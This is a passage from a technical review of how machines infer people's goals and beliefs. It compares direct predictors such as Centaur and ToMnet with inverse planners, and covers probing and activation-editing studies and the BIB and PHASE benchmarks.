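A loss of 0.44 means that Centaur gave people's actual choices a typical probability of 64%, compared with 57% for the specialised models. In logical reasoning, Centaur's figure was only 19%. When Centaur generated whole runs of an experiment that distinguishes planning from model-free learning, some runs looked like planning, some like model-free learning and some like a mixture, as people's runs do.

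Centaur's predictions are impressive, but they are weak evidence about goal inference. The specialised models were not inverse planners, and in many of the experiments participants are told what to aim for. In the slot-machine tasks, for instance, Centaur's prompt includes the instruction to win as many points as possible. The prompt therefore supplies the goal in these tasks, whereas ToMnet got goals through its training targets.

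Researchers have also disagreed about what such models learn. Some found that Centaur kept most of its accuracy when they cut the prompt down to the participant's earlier choices, which would make it a detector of patterns in button presses. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained fourteen smaller models on the same transcripts and replaced the content of the stimuli and feedback with generic placeholders. This removed 75.7% of what the models had learned and pushed their accuracy below chance. The oddness of the altered prompts may explain part of that drop, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the models used only earlier choices.

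The results on model size are more worrying for predicting behaviour in new situations. On new participants in familiar experiments, models with 0.6 to 1 billion parameters could match one with 70 billion. On eighteen experiments absent from the training data, the larger models were clearly better, and only three of the fourteen trained models beat an ordinary language model that had not been trained on the transcripts. Most of them had learned how people behave in particular experiments, which did not transfer well to new ones.

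Making a language model into a good assistant seems to make it a worse predictor of people. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested models on 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants. Models trained only to predict text nearly always predicted these responses better than versions further trained to follow instructions or reason. The gap was small, but in Alibaba's Qwen models it grew with each generation, from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. A likely explanation is that further training rewards correct answers, which people often don't give. Centaur's further training, which rewarded predicting people, improved its predictions even on new tasks.

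The same study also gave the models details about each participant, including age, nationality, education and questionnaire answers, but this made almost no difference to the predictions. Past behaviour appears to be more useful. *Cross-Centaur* (Asano, Suganuma and colleagues, 2026) had 591 people complete several of twelve tasks, which ranged from slot machines to dividing money, and trained a model to predict a person's choices in one task from their choices in another. ToMnet's character net does the same thing, but with past episodes instead of a transcript. When the two tasks were of different kinds, the new model's loss on choices involving risk or delay was 0.72, against 0.80 for Centaur. The gains depended on giving it the right person's transcript. They were also modest, since an ordinary language model given the same transcripts scored 0.74.

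### What the approach gains

A direct predictor has no list of goals that could omit the right one. If its training data include people who carry envelopes and stop at letter boxes, it can predict that the commuter will stop to post her letter, even though nobody thought to list posting a letter as a possible goal.

Direct prediction also needs no planner, and therefore no hand-written model of how the world responds to actions. Once trained, the network makes each prediction in one pass, however many goals an agent might have. This shifts the computation to training. In most of its experiments, ToMnet trained on 2 million batches of sixteen examples to learn about agents on a small grid.

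The greatest advantage of a direct predictor, at least for predicting people, is that it can learn systematic mistakes. The Boltzmann rule treats a habitual error as either noise or a sign of a different goal, but ToMnet learned the habits themselves. Among the agents with sight but no memory, it found two groups that Rabinowitz and colleagues had not known about. One group explored mazes by keeping a wall on the right, and the other by keeping one on the left. No goal explains this difference, but knowing it helps a good deal in predicting where an agent will go.

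### What the loss leaves mixed together

Suppose the commuter passes the bakery every morning and never goes in. She may dislike the place, not know that it sells coffee, or use a wheelchair and be unable to get up the steps. Each explanation gives a probability near zero that she will enter tomorrow, so a predictor built on any of them incurs the same loss. Separating what an agent wants from what it believes or can do therefore doesn't lower the loss. An inverse planner can't tell from these mornings which explanation is right either. But if its programmer included desires, beliefs and abilities as separate variables, it can keep all three explanations open until she reads a sign about the coffee or somebody installs a ramp.

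Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, make the same criticism of models trained only to predict people's movements accurately. Such a model can forecast where people with a given history tend to go, but it cannot predict where they would go if they believed a shop had closed, because it has no separate representation of their beliefs to change.

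A predictor may separate these things anyway if that helps it predict. When ToMnet observed the three kinds of neural-network agent, its character vector had eight numbers, and Rabinowitz and colleagues could find little order in them. They then added a term to the loss:

L_bottleneck = β·D_KL(q(e_char) ‖ p(e_char))

The term measures how far the description q of a particular agent departs from a standard description p that is the same for every agent. It penalises the network for storing information about an agent, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With this penalty, two of the numbers came to represent the kind of agent and two others its preferred object. The separation therefore depended on a term unrelated to accuracy, and on a population in which the experimenters had combined every kind of agent with every preference. Human data are rarely so balanced, since people tend to know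 most about the shops they already like.

The blind agents show that a value learner trained only to predict behaviour could miss an agent's preferences. Each blind agent had a preferred object, meaning the one it was rewarded for reaching in training, but it couldn't see where that object was and so never headed for it. ToMnet's summary of a blind agent therefore contained nothing about its preference. This didn't make the predictions less accurate, because the preference didn't affect how the agent moved. But a machine using that summary to help the agent by bringing it an object would have no basis for choosing which one.

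## Goal variables that are learned

ToMnet's summaries sometimes came to encode which object an agent preferred most, although nobody had explicitly trained the network to identify it. A network can therefore develop something like a goal variable during ordinary training. Designers can also give a network an empty slot for a goal and either let it learn what to put there or teach it with labelled examples. In every case, a value learner can use the variable only if its value can be set.

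### Why decoding a goal is not enough

In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) trained three agents to spread out over three landmarks. Each agent saw where the others were, but not where they were heading. A linear probe on an agent's first hidden layer predicted which landmark another agent would cover with 50 to 70% accuracy, compared with 33% by chance. A probe on the agent's raw inputs was less accurate, so the network had made the information easier to extract linearly.

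The probe did not show that the agents acted on this information, and Matiisen and colleagues did not edit it to find out. Another of their experiments gives some reason for doubt. Under the standard training method the agents had settled into favourite landmarks, and one of them almost always took the third. When two scripted partners occupied other landmarks and left only the first or second free, that agent's team covered all three landmarks in 5% of episodes at most. An agent that responded to its partners' goals would have gone to the free landmark. (The decoding figures come from a variant that shuffled the agents' order in each episode, which coped better with scripted partners.)

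Probes can mislead because they are trained models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that a probe may pick up something merely correlated with its target, and that a powerful enough probe can score well by exploiting noise. Even if the information is there, later layers may not use it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) gives examples from image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from the activity for the objects, but replacing that activity no longer affected the model's answer. In the middle layers, replacing it changed the answer even though probes recovered little about the count, so a probe's failure to find a goal variable does not rule one out.

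The language model that Arghal and colleagues tested in grid mazes is a harder case. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right on the map that the probes decoded. This suggests the model was acting on a blurred version of that map. The researchers then replaced some of the model's activity with activity from a maze where the goal or the agent was in a different square. The model's choices changed only when they did this in every layer at once, and only at the tokens that described the maze or the token just before the move. Editing a single layer at the kind of position where the probes had read the map had no effect. The model may store the goal in many places, so changing one copy makes no difference. Researchers can decode the goal at those positions but have not yet found an edit there that sets it.

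### A plan that nobody designed

The clearest success at editing comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid, and a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* studies an agent with no built-in planner or model of the game. The researchers guessed that if the agent planned, it would record for each square whether a box would later leave it, and in which direction. They trained probes to read one of five answers for every square: up, down, left, right or never.

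Each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer of the agent stored for a single square. With 160 parameters, it was too small to solve the puzzle by itself, and similar probes given the raw board did far worse. When the researchers drew the decoded directions as arrows, the arrows formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the agent sometimes abandoned a route that turned out to be blocked. Forcing the agent to wait five steps before its first move made the decoded plans more accurate.

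To test whether the agent used these plans, the researchers wrote new ones into it:

g′(x, y) = g(x, y) + w_k

Here g(x, y) is the list of numbers stored for the square at (x, y), and w_k is the direction the probe learned for answer k. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. They then added the w_k for "never" to squares on the short route and the w_k for an arrow to the start of the long one. After edits to the final layer, the agent walked the long route in 98.8% of levels and pushed the box along the long route in 80.6%. With random directions of similar size, the figures were 27.8% and 4.1%. Edits to the first layer were less reliable for boxes, at 56.2% against 31.5% with random directions.

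Researchers can therefore both decode and set the Sokoban agent's plan. But the agent always had the same goal, and the targets were always visible, so the experiment could not separate the goal from the plan. The plan also concerns the agent's own future moves, whereas an observer needs a variable for what somebody else wants or believes.

### What language models represent about other people

Researchers can look for such variables in language models, because a short story can specify what a character knows. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhu and colleagues, who trained probes on the activity of two small models as the models processed stories about false beliefs. Pushing the models' activity along the probes' directions changed their answers, including on tasks that the probes had not been trained on. Later work by Bortoletto and colleagues found that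 irrelevant changes of wording disturbed a model's representation of a character's belief, but not its representation of the true situation.

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) worked out in more detail how a model answers such questions. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the model is asked what one of them believes a container holds. The model marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. To answer, it uses the character and container to find the marker of the right drink, then uses that marker to fetch the drink's name.

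The evidence for this comes from an experiment with two stories, one whose correct answer was "coffee" and one whose correct answer was "tea". Prakash and colleagues copied the model's activity at the last token of the tea story into the coffee story. If that activity contained the answer, the model should output "tea". When they copied activity in the middle layers, the model instead output "beer", the first drink mentioned in the coffee story. Tea had been the first drink in its own story, so the copied activity had carried the position of the answer. Copying produced "tea" only in later layers. Someone who used a probe to decode "tea" from the middle layers could easily have misjudged what the model was representing.

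The variable may not be specific to minds. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) compared stories about outdated beliefs with stories about outdated photographs and with Python code in which a copied list keeps its old values after the original changes. Mostly the same attention heads responded in all three. The researchers computed how the activity of 22 of these heads differed between matching and mismatched cases, and added the difference while the model answered questions about beliefs. The difference computed from photographs shifted the model's preference between the two possible answers by 23.2 logits (the raw scores behind its probabilities), compared with 20.9 for beliefs and 15.6 for code. Transfer to questions about code was weaker, and there the belief difference had only 36% of the effect of the code difference.

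So these heads signal something closer to "this record is out of date" than to "she believes". This signal is enough to predict where a character will look for a moved object. But a machine could not use it to determine whether the commuter avoids the bakery because she is misinformed about it, unless other parts of the model supply her reasons. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the model also has mechanisms specific to beliefs.

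Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, looked for something closer to a goal: whether a person sharing something they made, such as a birdhouse, wants the model to recognise the achievement or criticise the work. Kwon wrote 120 messages in pairs that ended with identical words, so that only an earlier sentence revealed what the sender wanted. A probe on a small Qwen model identified the wish perfectly, even for phrasings it had not been trained on, while a classifier that used only the words performed at chance. When the sender only implied the wish, for instance by mentioning that the object was a birthday present, probes on six models still identified it 87 to 95% of the time, compared with 65% using the words alone.

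Yet the small Qwen model's replies often didn't reflect what it represented. When senders wanted recognition, it held back unsolicited feedback in only 65% of its replies. Kwon then added a direction associated with the wish for recognition to the model's activity, and the figure rose to 98%. Three of the six models had a clear gap between what they represented and how they replied, while the other three mostly responded as the sender wanted without any change to their activity.

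Finding an edit that improved the replies took some searching. The average difference between the two kinds of message, at the layer where the probe worked best, did not improve them. A direction from a classifier at a later layer did, although at full strength it could also make the model ignore an explicit request for feedback. The variable can therefore be set, but only crudely, and it covers only one choice between two wishes. Even so, the model had inferred what someone wanted without anyone designing a goal variable, and then did something else. This matters for value learning because a machine needs to let a person's goal guide its actions as well as infer it.

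### Goals that an agent practises

Searching a trained network for a goal variable may fail, so another approach is to build in the variable and let the network learn how to set it. Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2025), in *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*, do this with an agent that learns by practising on its own, without demonstrations or outside rewards. A goal is a state of the world written as a vector, such as the position a simulated four-legged robot should reach.

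The agent keeps a memory of the states it has visited. At each round it picks the one that looks rarest and tries to get back there, which pushes it to explore. From these attempts it learns a function that compares two probabilities:

f(s, a, g) = log [ p(g later | s, a) / p(g) ]

The numerator is the probability that the agent is at g at some later time if it takes action a in state s and then pursues g, with sooner arrivals counting for more. The denominator is how common g is among all visited states. If an action makes g ten times more likely than usual, f is log 10, or about 2.3. The method is *contrastive* because the network learns f by distinguishing states that followed an action from states drawn at random. The agent's policy favours actions with a high f for the current goal, with some bonus for acting randomly.

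Next, the agent must be able to watch someone else and infer the goal. Wantlin and colleagues start from Bayes' rule:

P(g | τ) ∝ P(g) · exp(Σₜ r_g(sₜ, aₜ) − log Z_g)

Here τ is the demonstration, and r_g is the reward that each step would earn if g were the goal. Z_g measures how much reward the possible paths tend to collect if g is the goal. It corrects for people spending a lot of time in places that are not their goal. Wantlin and colleagues give the example of someone who takes a six-hour flight to a three-hour wedding but does not enjoy flights twice as much as weddings.

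Suppose the commuter walks to the café, spending six minutes on the high street and three in the café, and that each minute at a goal earns a reward of 1. Without Z_g, the high street is e³, or about 20, times as probable a goal as the café. But nearly every walk in town goes along the high street and few go into the café, so suppose log Z_g is 5 for the street and 0.5 for the café. The correction subtracts these from the rewards, giving exponents of 6 − 5 = 1 for the street and 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 for the café, which makes the café about 4.5 times as probable as the street.

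Computing Z_g directly is difficult, so the agent trains a second network to estimate the goal from a path. It trains this network on its own practice runs, whose goals it knows because it chose them, whereas GRAIL needed someone to record an agent pursuing each known goal. The network makes a separate estimate from each step and multiplies the estimates together, so it can also work from an unfinished demonstration. The agent then passes the inferred goal vector to its policy to pursue the goal.

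Wantlin and colleagues prove that this procedure recovers the right distribution over goals, assuming that the demonstrator is pursuing a goal state in the nearly optimal, slightly random way the model describes, and that the agent's training has fully succeeded. They also prove that an earlier method, forward-backward representations, can fail even after perfect training. That method infers a reward by averaging learned summaries of the states in the demonstration, and in some environments this makes it imitate a person pursuing one goal with behaviour suited to another.

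In the tests, the agent saw one demonstration at a time from a trained expert policy. It earned a larger share of the expert's reward than the forward-backward method in every environment. It also beat a simple rule that copied the expert's action from the most similar demonstrated state. That rule earned less than 20% of the expert's reward in the harder environments. On a simple robot arm, practice with self-chosen goals could bring the agent close to the expert's level.

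These conditions favoured the new method. The experts in the main tests were trained with the same family of algorithm as the imitator, so they behaved much as it assumed. The forward-backward method was tested without the large set of recorded data it usually starts with. In several tasks the robot could reach its goal and stay there, so the last state of the demonstration was almost enough to identify the goal, and an agent that took that state as the goal also scored well.

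In further tests, the experts earned rewards for running at a certain speed or jumping to a certain height rather than for reaching a place. The agent still came closer to the experts' performance than the forward-backward method did, but only after the researchers had added height and velocity to the description of a goal. The agent fills in the goal variable itself, but people still decide what kinds of goal it can describe. The vector also works from new starting points only in the environment where the agent practised, just as the coordinates of the commuter's café would not help the agent find her a coffee in another town.

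### Goals taught from labels

Designers can train a network to learn separate variables for what someone wants and what someone believes. Doering and colleagues test their version, Structured Machine Theory of Mind, on simulated pedestrians who move between 24 destinations, four for each of six activities such as eating and studying.

Each pedestrian has fixed preferences and a list of destinations they believe are open. All 24 destinations are open, so any belief that one has closed is false. For each trip, the simulator draws an activity from the pedestrian's preferences and then chooses a destination for that activity from the pedestrian's list. The pedestrian walks there by a nearly shortest path.

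The network sees ten of a pedestrian's past trips, five recent ones, and the current trip so far. From the ten past trips, it estimates how much the pedestrian likes each destination. It estimates beliefs by comparing the past trips with the recent ones, since someone who used to visit the gym and has stopped may think that it has closed. A final network then predicts the destination:

destination scores = F(π̂, b̂, z)

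Here π̂ is the list of 24 estimated preferences, b̂ is the list of 24 estimated beliefs, and z summarises the current path. F receives nothing else about the pedestrian's history, so what the network has learned from earlier trips can affect the prediction only through this *bottleneck* of preferences and beliefs. During training, the loss penalises errors in the estimated preferences, estimated beliefs and predicted destination, measured against the true values recorded by the simulator.

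Doering and colleagues compared this network with others that lacked some of its parts, and with an inverse planner. The table gives the percentage of trips for which each predictor predicted the right destination. The pedestrians had appeared in training, but their combinations of false beliefs were new.

| Predictor | Half the path seen | Three quarters | Whole path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current path only | 25.8 | 40.4 | 42.5 |
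| Earlier trips too, but no preference or belief labels | 26.3 | 38.8 | 41.3 |
| Earlier trips and labels, but no bottleneck | 28.5 | 40.3 | 43.6 |
| Earlier trips, labels and bottleneck | 34.4 | 47.9 | 51.9 |
| Informed inverse planner | 34.0 | 48.3 | 94.4 |

The bottleneck seems to help more than the labels alone. With the whole path visible, labels raised accuracy by about 2 points, and routing the prediction through preferences and beliefs raised it by another 8. But this advantage may not be reliable. In a separate comparison on familiar kinds of belief, with five training runs for each network, accuracy was 25.3% without the bottleneck and only 19.6% with it. Doering and colleagues therefore base their argument for the bottleneck on the ability to edit the variables, and claim only that it keeps accuracy competitive.

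The planner's large lead at the end of the path also needs careful interpretation. The planner is "informed" because it assumes nearly shortest paths, which is how the simulator generates them. Given the whole path, including the destination, usually only one answer fits. The neural networks average over all the steps, which reduces the influence of the last and most informative one. With three quarters of the path visible, the planner and the bottleneck network performed almost equally well.

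### Editing the desires and beliefs

The bottleneck lets an experimenter change a pedestrian's estimated desires and immediately see a new prediction. Halfway along each path, Doering and colleagues replaced the estimated preferences with those typical of trips for a different activity, such as eating instead of attending class. The probability of destinations for the new activity rose by about 15 percentage points on average, and by about 34 points when the new preferences included only that activity. The effect was nearly as large for pedestrians who had not appeared in training.

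Editing beliefs had much less effect. The researchers marked the pedestrian's real destination as closed and the alternatives for the same activity as open. The probability of the real destination fell by only 1.5 points for familiar pedestrians and 2.4 points for new ones. It should have fallen to zero, because pedestrians in the simulator never set out for a place they believe is closed. For familiar pedestrians, the drop was not statistically clear once the analysis allowed for repeated trips by the same person.

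One reason is that the network was poor at detecting false beliefs. Its F1 score for finding the destinations that a pedestrian wrongly thought closed was 33.3%, while marking every destination as closed would have given roughly 24%. Its overall accuracy on beliefs was 76.1%, but always answering "open" would have been right about 86% of the time, because pedestrians believed that share of destinations to be open. The F1 score rose to about 52% when the researchers added pedestrians with many more false beliefs to the training data, which suggests that the scarcity of such examples was a large part of the problem.

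Beliefs also contributed very little to the main task. Removing the belief variable changed the accuracy of the predicted destinations by less than 1 point, whereas removing the desire variable reduced it substantially. A designer who wanted only accurate predictions could therefore leave out the belief variable.

Changing a prediction in the expected direction is still a fairly weak test, so Doering and colleagues compared the edited predictions with what the simulated pedestrians would have done. They made the same change of desire or belief in the simulator and ran it to get a new destination. The network's top prediction matched that destination in only 6 to 22% of cases, depending on the kind of edit and on how common false beliefs were. The destination was among the network's top five predictions in 33 to 47% of cases, compared with about 21% for five random guesses from the 24 destinations.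 The best results came from editing desires after training with many false beliefs. In the ordinary setting, closing the original destination did not reliably lower its probability in this test. The variables can be set, but the edited predictions are only a rough guide to what a pedestrian would do.

### Where the labels came from

All of this depends on labels for preferences and beliefs, which do not exist for real people. They were available for every simulated pedestrian because the simulator had generated those preferences and beliefs. A city's records may show that the commuter walked past the bakery on Tuesday, but not whether she likes its coffee or believes that it sells any. The network needed labels for every trip during training, though not afterwards.

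Doering and colleagues suggest substitutes. For desires, researchers could group the places a person has visited by location and type of activity. For beliefs, they could look for people who change their route only after a public announcement that a service has stopped, which would suggest that these people had thought it was running. Researchers could then use real disruptions with known announcement times to test whether editing a belief predicts the right change of route.

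The belief labels would be noisy, but a known announcement is at least evidence of what people had and had not heard. The desire labels have a more basic weakness, because they come from the same behaviour that the network is supposed to explain. If the commuter has never entered the bakery, the label will treat this as a lack of interest, whatever her reason for staying out. A network trained on that label would have a readable and editable variable called "desire", but it would only summarise where she goes.

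## Tests that set the two kinds of observer side by side

Building a goal variable into an observer takes effort and usually slows inference, so it should improve the results. Researchers have tested this by showing inverse planners and direct predictors the same short animations. The planners have mostly performed better, sometimes by a wide margin, but they also started with more information.

### Eight clips and an ending

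Babies tend to look longer at events that surprise them. Psychologists therefore show a baby one kind of event several times, then time how long it looks at each of two endings. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) adapts this method to test machines. The observer first processes eight familiarisation clips of a simple shape moving around a grid, then a ninth clip, once with an expected ending and once with an unexpected one. Each ending gets a surprise score, which for a predictor is its largest error on any single step. The observer passes if the unexpected ending scores higher, so guessing would succeed half the time.

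In the preference test, the shape goes to the same one of two objects eight times, always in roughly the same place, and then the objects trade places. An observer that has inferred the shape's goal expects it to go to the same object in its new place, while one that has learned only the shape's route expects it to go to the old place. Going to the old place is the unexpected ending, but it looks more like the earlier clips, so an observer that only matches appearances gets the answer wrong.

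Other tests check whether the observer

- ties a preference to one agent and not to a newcomer;
- expects an agent to settle for its second choice only when barriers seal off the first;
- expects a short path once an obstacle has gone, unless the agent has always taken pointless detours;
- expects an agent to fetch a key only when a locked barrier stands in its way.

Gandhi and colleagues tested three predictors modelled on ToMnet. Two used behaviour cloning to predict the agent's next move. One of these summarised the earlier clips with a simple network, and the other used a recurrent network. The third predictor predicted the next frame of the video. BIB supplies 28,000 training episodes, which all have expected endings and are simpler than the tests. For example, agents in training chose between two objects only when both were right beside them.

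The planner came a year later, from some of the researchers behind SIPS. Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022), in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, used ordinary inverse planning within each clip and added a way to learn an agent's lasting preferences from one clip to the next. If it is clear which object the agent wanted each time, the rule for preferences reduces to

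P(g next) = (n_g + 1) / (N + G)

Here G is the number of objects, N is the number of earlier clips, and n_g is how often the agent chose object g. If there are two objects and the agent has gone to the same one eight times, the probability that it does so again is 9/10. If it then goes to the other object, about 0.9 of the probability shifts from one goal to the other, and the size of this shift is one of the planner's measures of surprise. For a new agent N is 0, so each object starts at 1/2 and neither choice is very surprising. If the agent can't reach its favourite object, the planner drops that object from the list and gives its probability to the other one. The planner also infers the rationality parameter β for each agent, so after eight clips of detours, another detour produces little surprise.

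The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each observer was more surprised by the unexpected ending. The last two columns give results for predictors that other researchers built later.

| Test | Inverse planner (2022) | Simple cloning (2021) | Recurrent cloning (2021) | Video prediction (2021) | Video transformer (2023) | Graph network (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 99.7 | 26.3 | 48.3 | 47.6 | 80.8 | 48.5 |
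| New agent | 99.2 | 48.7 | 48.2 | 50.3 | 49.2 | 74.9 |
| Unreachable favourite | 99.7 | 76.9 | 81.6 | 74.0 | 85.5 | 85.8 |
| Short path, familiar detour as the alternative | 94.9 | 94.0 | 92.8 | 99.2 | 97.5 | 98.1 |
| Short path, detour of equal duration | 97.2 | 99.1 | 99.1 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 100.0 |
| Agent that always took detours | 96.6 | 73.8 | 56.5 | 50.1 | 34.1 | 85.7 |
| Key, no barrier | 98.8 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 99.7 | 97.9 | 78.4 |
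| Key, barrier not in the way | 97.0 | 55.2 | 78.2 | 77.0 | 91.9 | 52.4 |
| Key, barrier sometimes in the way | 99.7 | 47.1 | 56.8 | 62.9 | 64.2 | 83.5 |

The simple cloning model's 26.3% on preferences is more revealing than a score near chance, because it means the model usually predicted that the agent would return to the old place. The observer who had learned only the commuter's left turn would make the same mistake. The other two original predictors did not use the agent's history and picked the closer object in about 70% of trials. Gandhi and colleagues found these failures surprising, because the training clips had included agents that stuck to one of two objects. They suggest that the recurrent networks did poorly on the test clips because the agents' journeys were longer.

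The predictors were excellent at predicting short paths. All three beat the planner when the detour took as long as the direct route, possibly because the planner used a coarse grid while the agents moved smoothly. Nearly every agent in training took short paths, so the networks could store this pattern in their weights. A preference, however, is specific to one agent, so the network has to infer it from the eight clips. In ToMnet's terms, what the weights had learned generalised to the new scenes better than the character vector did.

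### Predictors that came later

Hein and Diepold (2023), in *Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants and Video Transformers*, replaced the recurrent network with a video transformer, which can directly compare any moment of an earlier clip with the current one. Its only input was the video frames, and it learned to predict the next frame and the agent's next position. The score on preferences rose to 80.8%, or 82.1% when they averaged the network's error over the clip. The network had no built-in goal variable, so direct prediction can work on this task even though the 2021 predictors failed.

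The way the transformer reached its answers is less encouraging. It did almost equally well with one familiarisation clip as with eight, and in about half of cases the part of the clip that mattered most came from the last two frames, when the agent was arriving at its object. In the tests with a key, the network usually predicted that the key would vanish at the first step, even when the agent was far away from it. In training the key had always been next to the agent and so had always vanished early, and the network had learned this timing without learning what makes the key vanish.

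Hein and Diepold also trained probes on the transformer. The probes could decode the positions of agents, keys and locks, and could decode the positions of goals less accurately. This alone does not show that the network used that information.

In *Neural Reasoning about Agents' Goals, Preferences, and Actions*, Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling (2024) gave a graph network called IRENE a list of every entity's type, shape, colour and position instead of raw video. IRENE scored 74.9% on the test with a new agent, where all the earlier predictors had scored at chance, and it was the best predictor at telling wasteful agents from efficient ones. But it scored at chance on preferences, where the video transformer did well.

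One variant of Bortoletto and colleagues' network shows how hard these scores are to interpret. When they gave the network only information about which entities were next to each other, its score rose to 98.2% on the new-agent test and 99.7% on the test with agents that always took detours. But it fell to 31.7% and 37.6% on the two basic tests of short paths, which every other network had nearly solved. A network that doesn't predict short paths is unlikely to have learned what makes some agents wasteful, so it probably passed the detour test for another reason.

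The planner beats all five predictors in the table on six of the nine tests and loses to at least one of them on the other three. Newer benchmarks are harder. *An Infant-Cognition Inspired Machine Benchmark for Identifying Agency, Affiliation, Belief, and Intention*, by Li, Yasuda and colleagues (2024), adds eight tests, most of which involve several agents. One resembles the Sally-Anne test of false beliefs. A transformer trained to predict video frames did better than earlier learned models on the original BIB, but poorly on the new tests. Li and colleagues compared this transformer with the BIB planner on the original tests but did not run the planner on the new ones. The planner's model covers one agent at a time and does not include false beliefs, so someone would have to extend it by hand before running it on the new tests.

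### What infants expected

In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) showed 11-month-olds clips from the benchmark over video calls and measured how long they looked at each ending. They grouped the tests into six tasks, with 47 to 49 infants in each.

The infants looked longer at the unexpected ending in only two tasks. They were surprised when an agent abandoned its usual object after the objects had swapped places, and when an efficient agent took a needless detour. In the other four tasks, the difference was too small to be reliable. In the task with a new agent, they even tended to look longer at the ending the designers labelled as expected, perhaps because the new agent was interesting. In the task with the key, they may not have understood what the key did.

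The planner's scores of over 96% on those other tasks therefore measure its agreement with the researchers who decided which endings should count as surprising, and are not evidence that it reasons like an infant. The video transformer expected agents that had always taken detours to become efficient in a new scene, so it scored only 34.1% on them, but the infants seemed to expect the same.

Infants had a clear advantage over the 2021 predictors in that they picked up the agent's preference for an object from eight clips, without thousands of training episodes in the same grid world. When Stojnić and colleagues compared the size of the infants' reactions with the predictors' surprise scores, all three predictors fitted worse than a dummy model that always gave a score of zero. This is weaker evidence against the predictors than it seems, because most of the infants' reactions were small and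 so close to zero.

### Two creatures pulling on one object

An observer can do well on BIB without stating what an agent wants. In PHASE, the collection of animations used to test SocialGNN, the observer has to name each creature's goal and classify the relationship between the two creatures in the video. There are 36 possible goals, such as getting the pink circle to the red landmark or keeping the other creature away from it. The creatures have limited fields of view and different strengths, so they may not be able to push every object.

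In their 2026 study of PHASE, Ying and colleagues showed 100 test videos to 200 people, and 20 people judged each one. On average, people named the right goal 78% of the time and the right relationship 89%.

For SIMPLE, the physics-based inverse planner in this study, a hypothesis specifies both creatures' goals, their strengths, and whether one of them wants to help or hinder the other. SIMPLE simulates what would happen if the hypothesis were true, and scores it by how closely the simulated positions ŝₜ match the observed positions sₜ:

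P(video | hypothesis) ∝ exp(−0.05 · Σₜ ‖sₜ − ŝₜ‖)

If one hypothesis's simulation misses the observed positions by a total of 20 units and another's misses by 60, the first hypothesis fits the video about 7 times (e²) as well. SIMPLE starts with 15 hypotheses. For each one, it picks a short stretch of video, favouring stretches where the simulation went wrong, and uses it to propose a replacement. It repeats this for six rounds.

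Ying and colleagues compared SIMPLE with three other models: a version of SocialGNN that they had extended to name goals, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and an inverse planner without physics. SIMPLE had the highest overall accuracy on both goals and relationships. Its accuracy on relationships did not differ reliably from people's in any of the four kinds of scenario, and its accuracy on goals differed in only one. Its probabilities correlated with the distribution of people's answers at 0.82 for goals and 0.78 for relationships, while every other model's correlations were below 0.6. The answers of two random halves of the human group correlated at 0.92 and 0.96 respectively, so SIMPLE did not capture everything that people's judgments have in common.

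The most instructive videos show both creatures gripping the same circle and pulling it towards different landmarks. The creatures and the circle move together, much as they would if two friends were carrying it. SocialGNN relied on such cues and often classified the struggle as cooperation. It identified the relationship correctly in 0% of competing scenarios, compared with 91% for SIMPLE. The test set contained few such videos, and the 95% interval for SIMPLE's score runs from 72 to 100%. SIMPLE can rule out cooperation because two creatures with the same destination would not produce such jerky motion in its simulation.

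SIMPLE was much worse at naming the goals in these videos, getting 59% of them right compared with 76% for people. In one video, a green creature steals a blue circle to take it to its own landmark. SIMPLE gave a high probability to the goal of keeping the circle away from the landmark where the red creature wanted it. The two creatures are adversaries under either goal, so the inferred relationship is right in both cases. But a machine that relied on this inference to help the green creature might hide the circle instead of delivering it to the green creature's landmark.

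### Who had the easier task

The BIB planner had a large advantage because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built in the assumptions that every agent has its own preferences, that agents give up on objects they can't reach, that some agents are less efficient than others, and that keys open locks. Each assumption corresponds to one of the tests. The predictors had to learn these things from clips that did not show the situations in the tests.

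The planner also had examples of what counts as implausible, while the predictors trained only on expected endings. A few weights turned the planner's measures of surprise into a final judgement, and the researchers tuned these weights mostly on 220 synthetic episodes that resembled the tests. Bortoletto and colleagues said they left the planner out of their own comparison because of its strong assumptions and tailored measure of surprise.

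The planner also received the exact positions of everything in the scene, while most of the predictors had to work from images, but this advantage seems to have mattered less. IRENE had the positions too and was still at chance on preferences, where the video transformer reached about 80% from images alone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also report that a version of their planner that extracted positions from 3D scenes performed about as well. The planner's lead on preferences probably came from its assumptions about agents, so the result is good evidence that those assumptions are useful. It provides little evidence about whether a predictor could learn them from more varied data.

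The predictors in the BIB comparisons were also tiny by current standards. The video transformer had about 770,000 parameters and the two cloning models had just under a million each, while Centaur, the language model trained on psychology experiments, has 70 billion.

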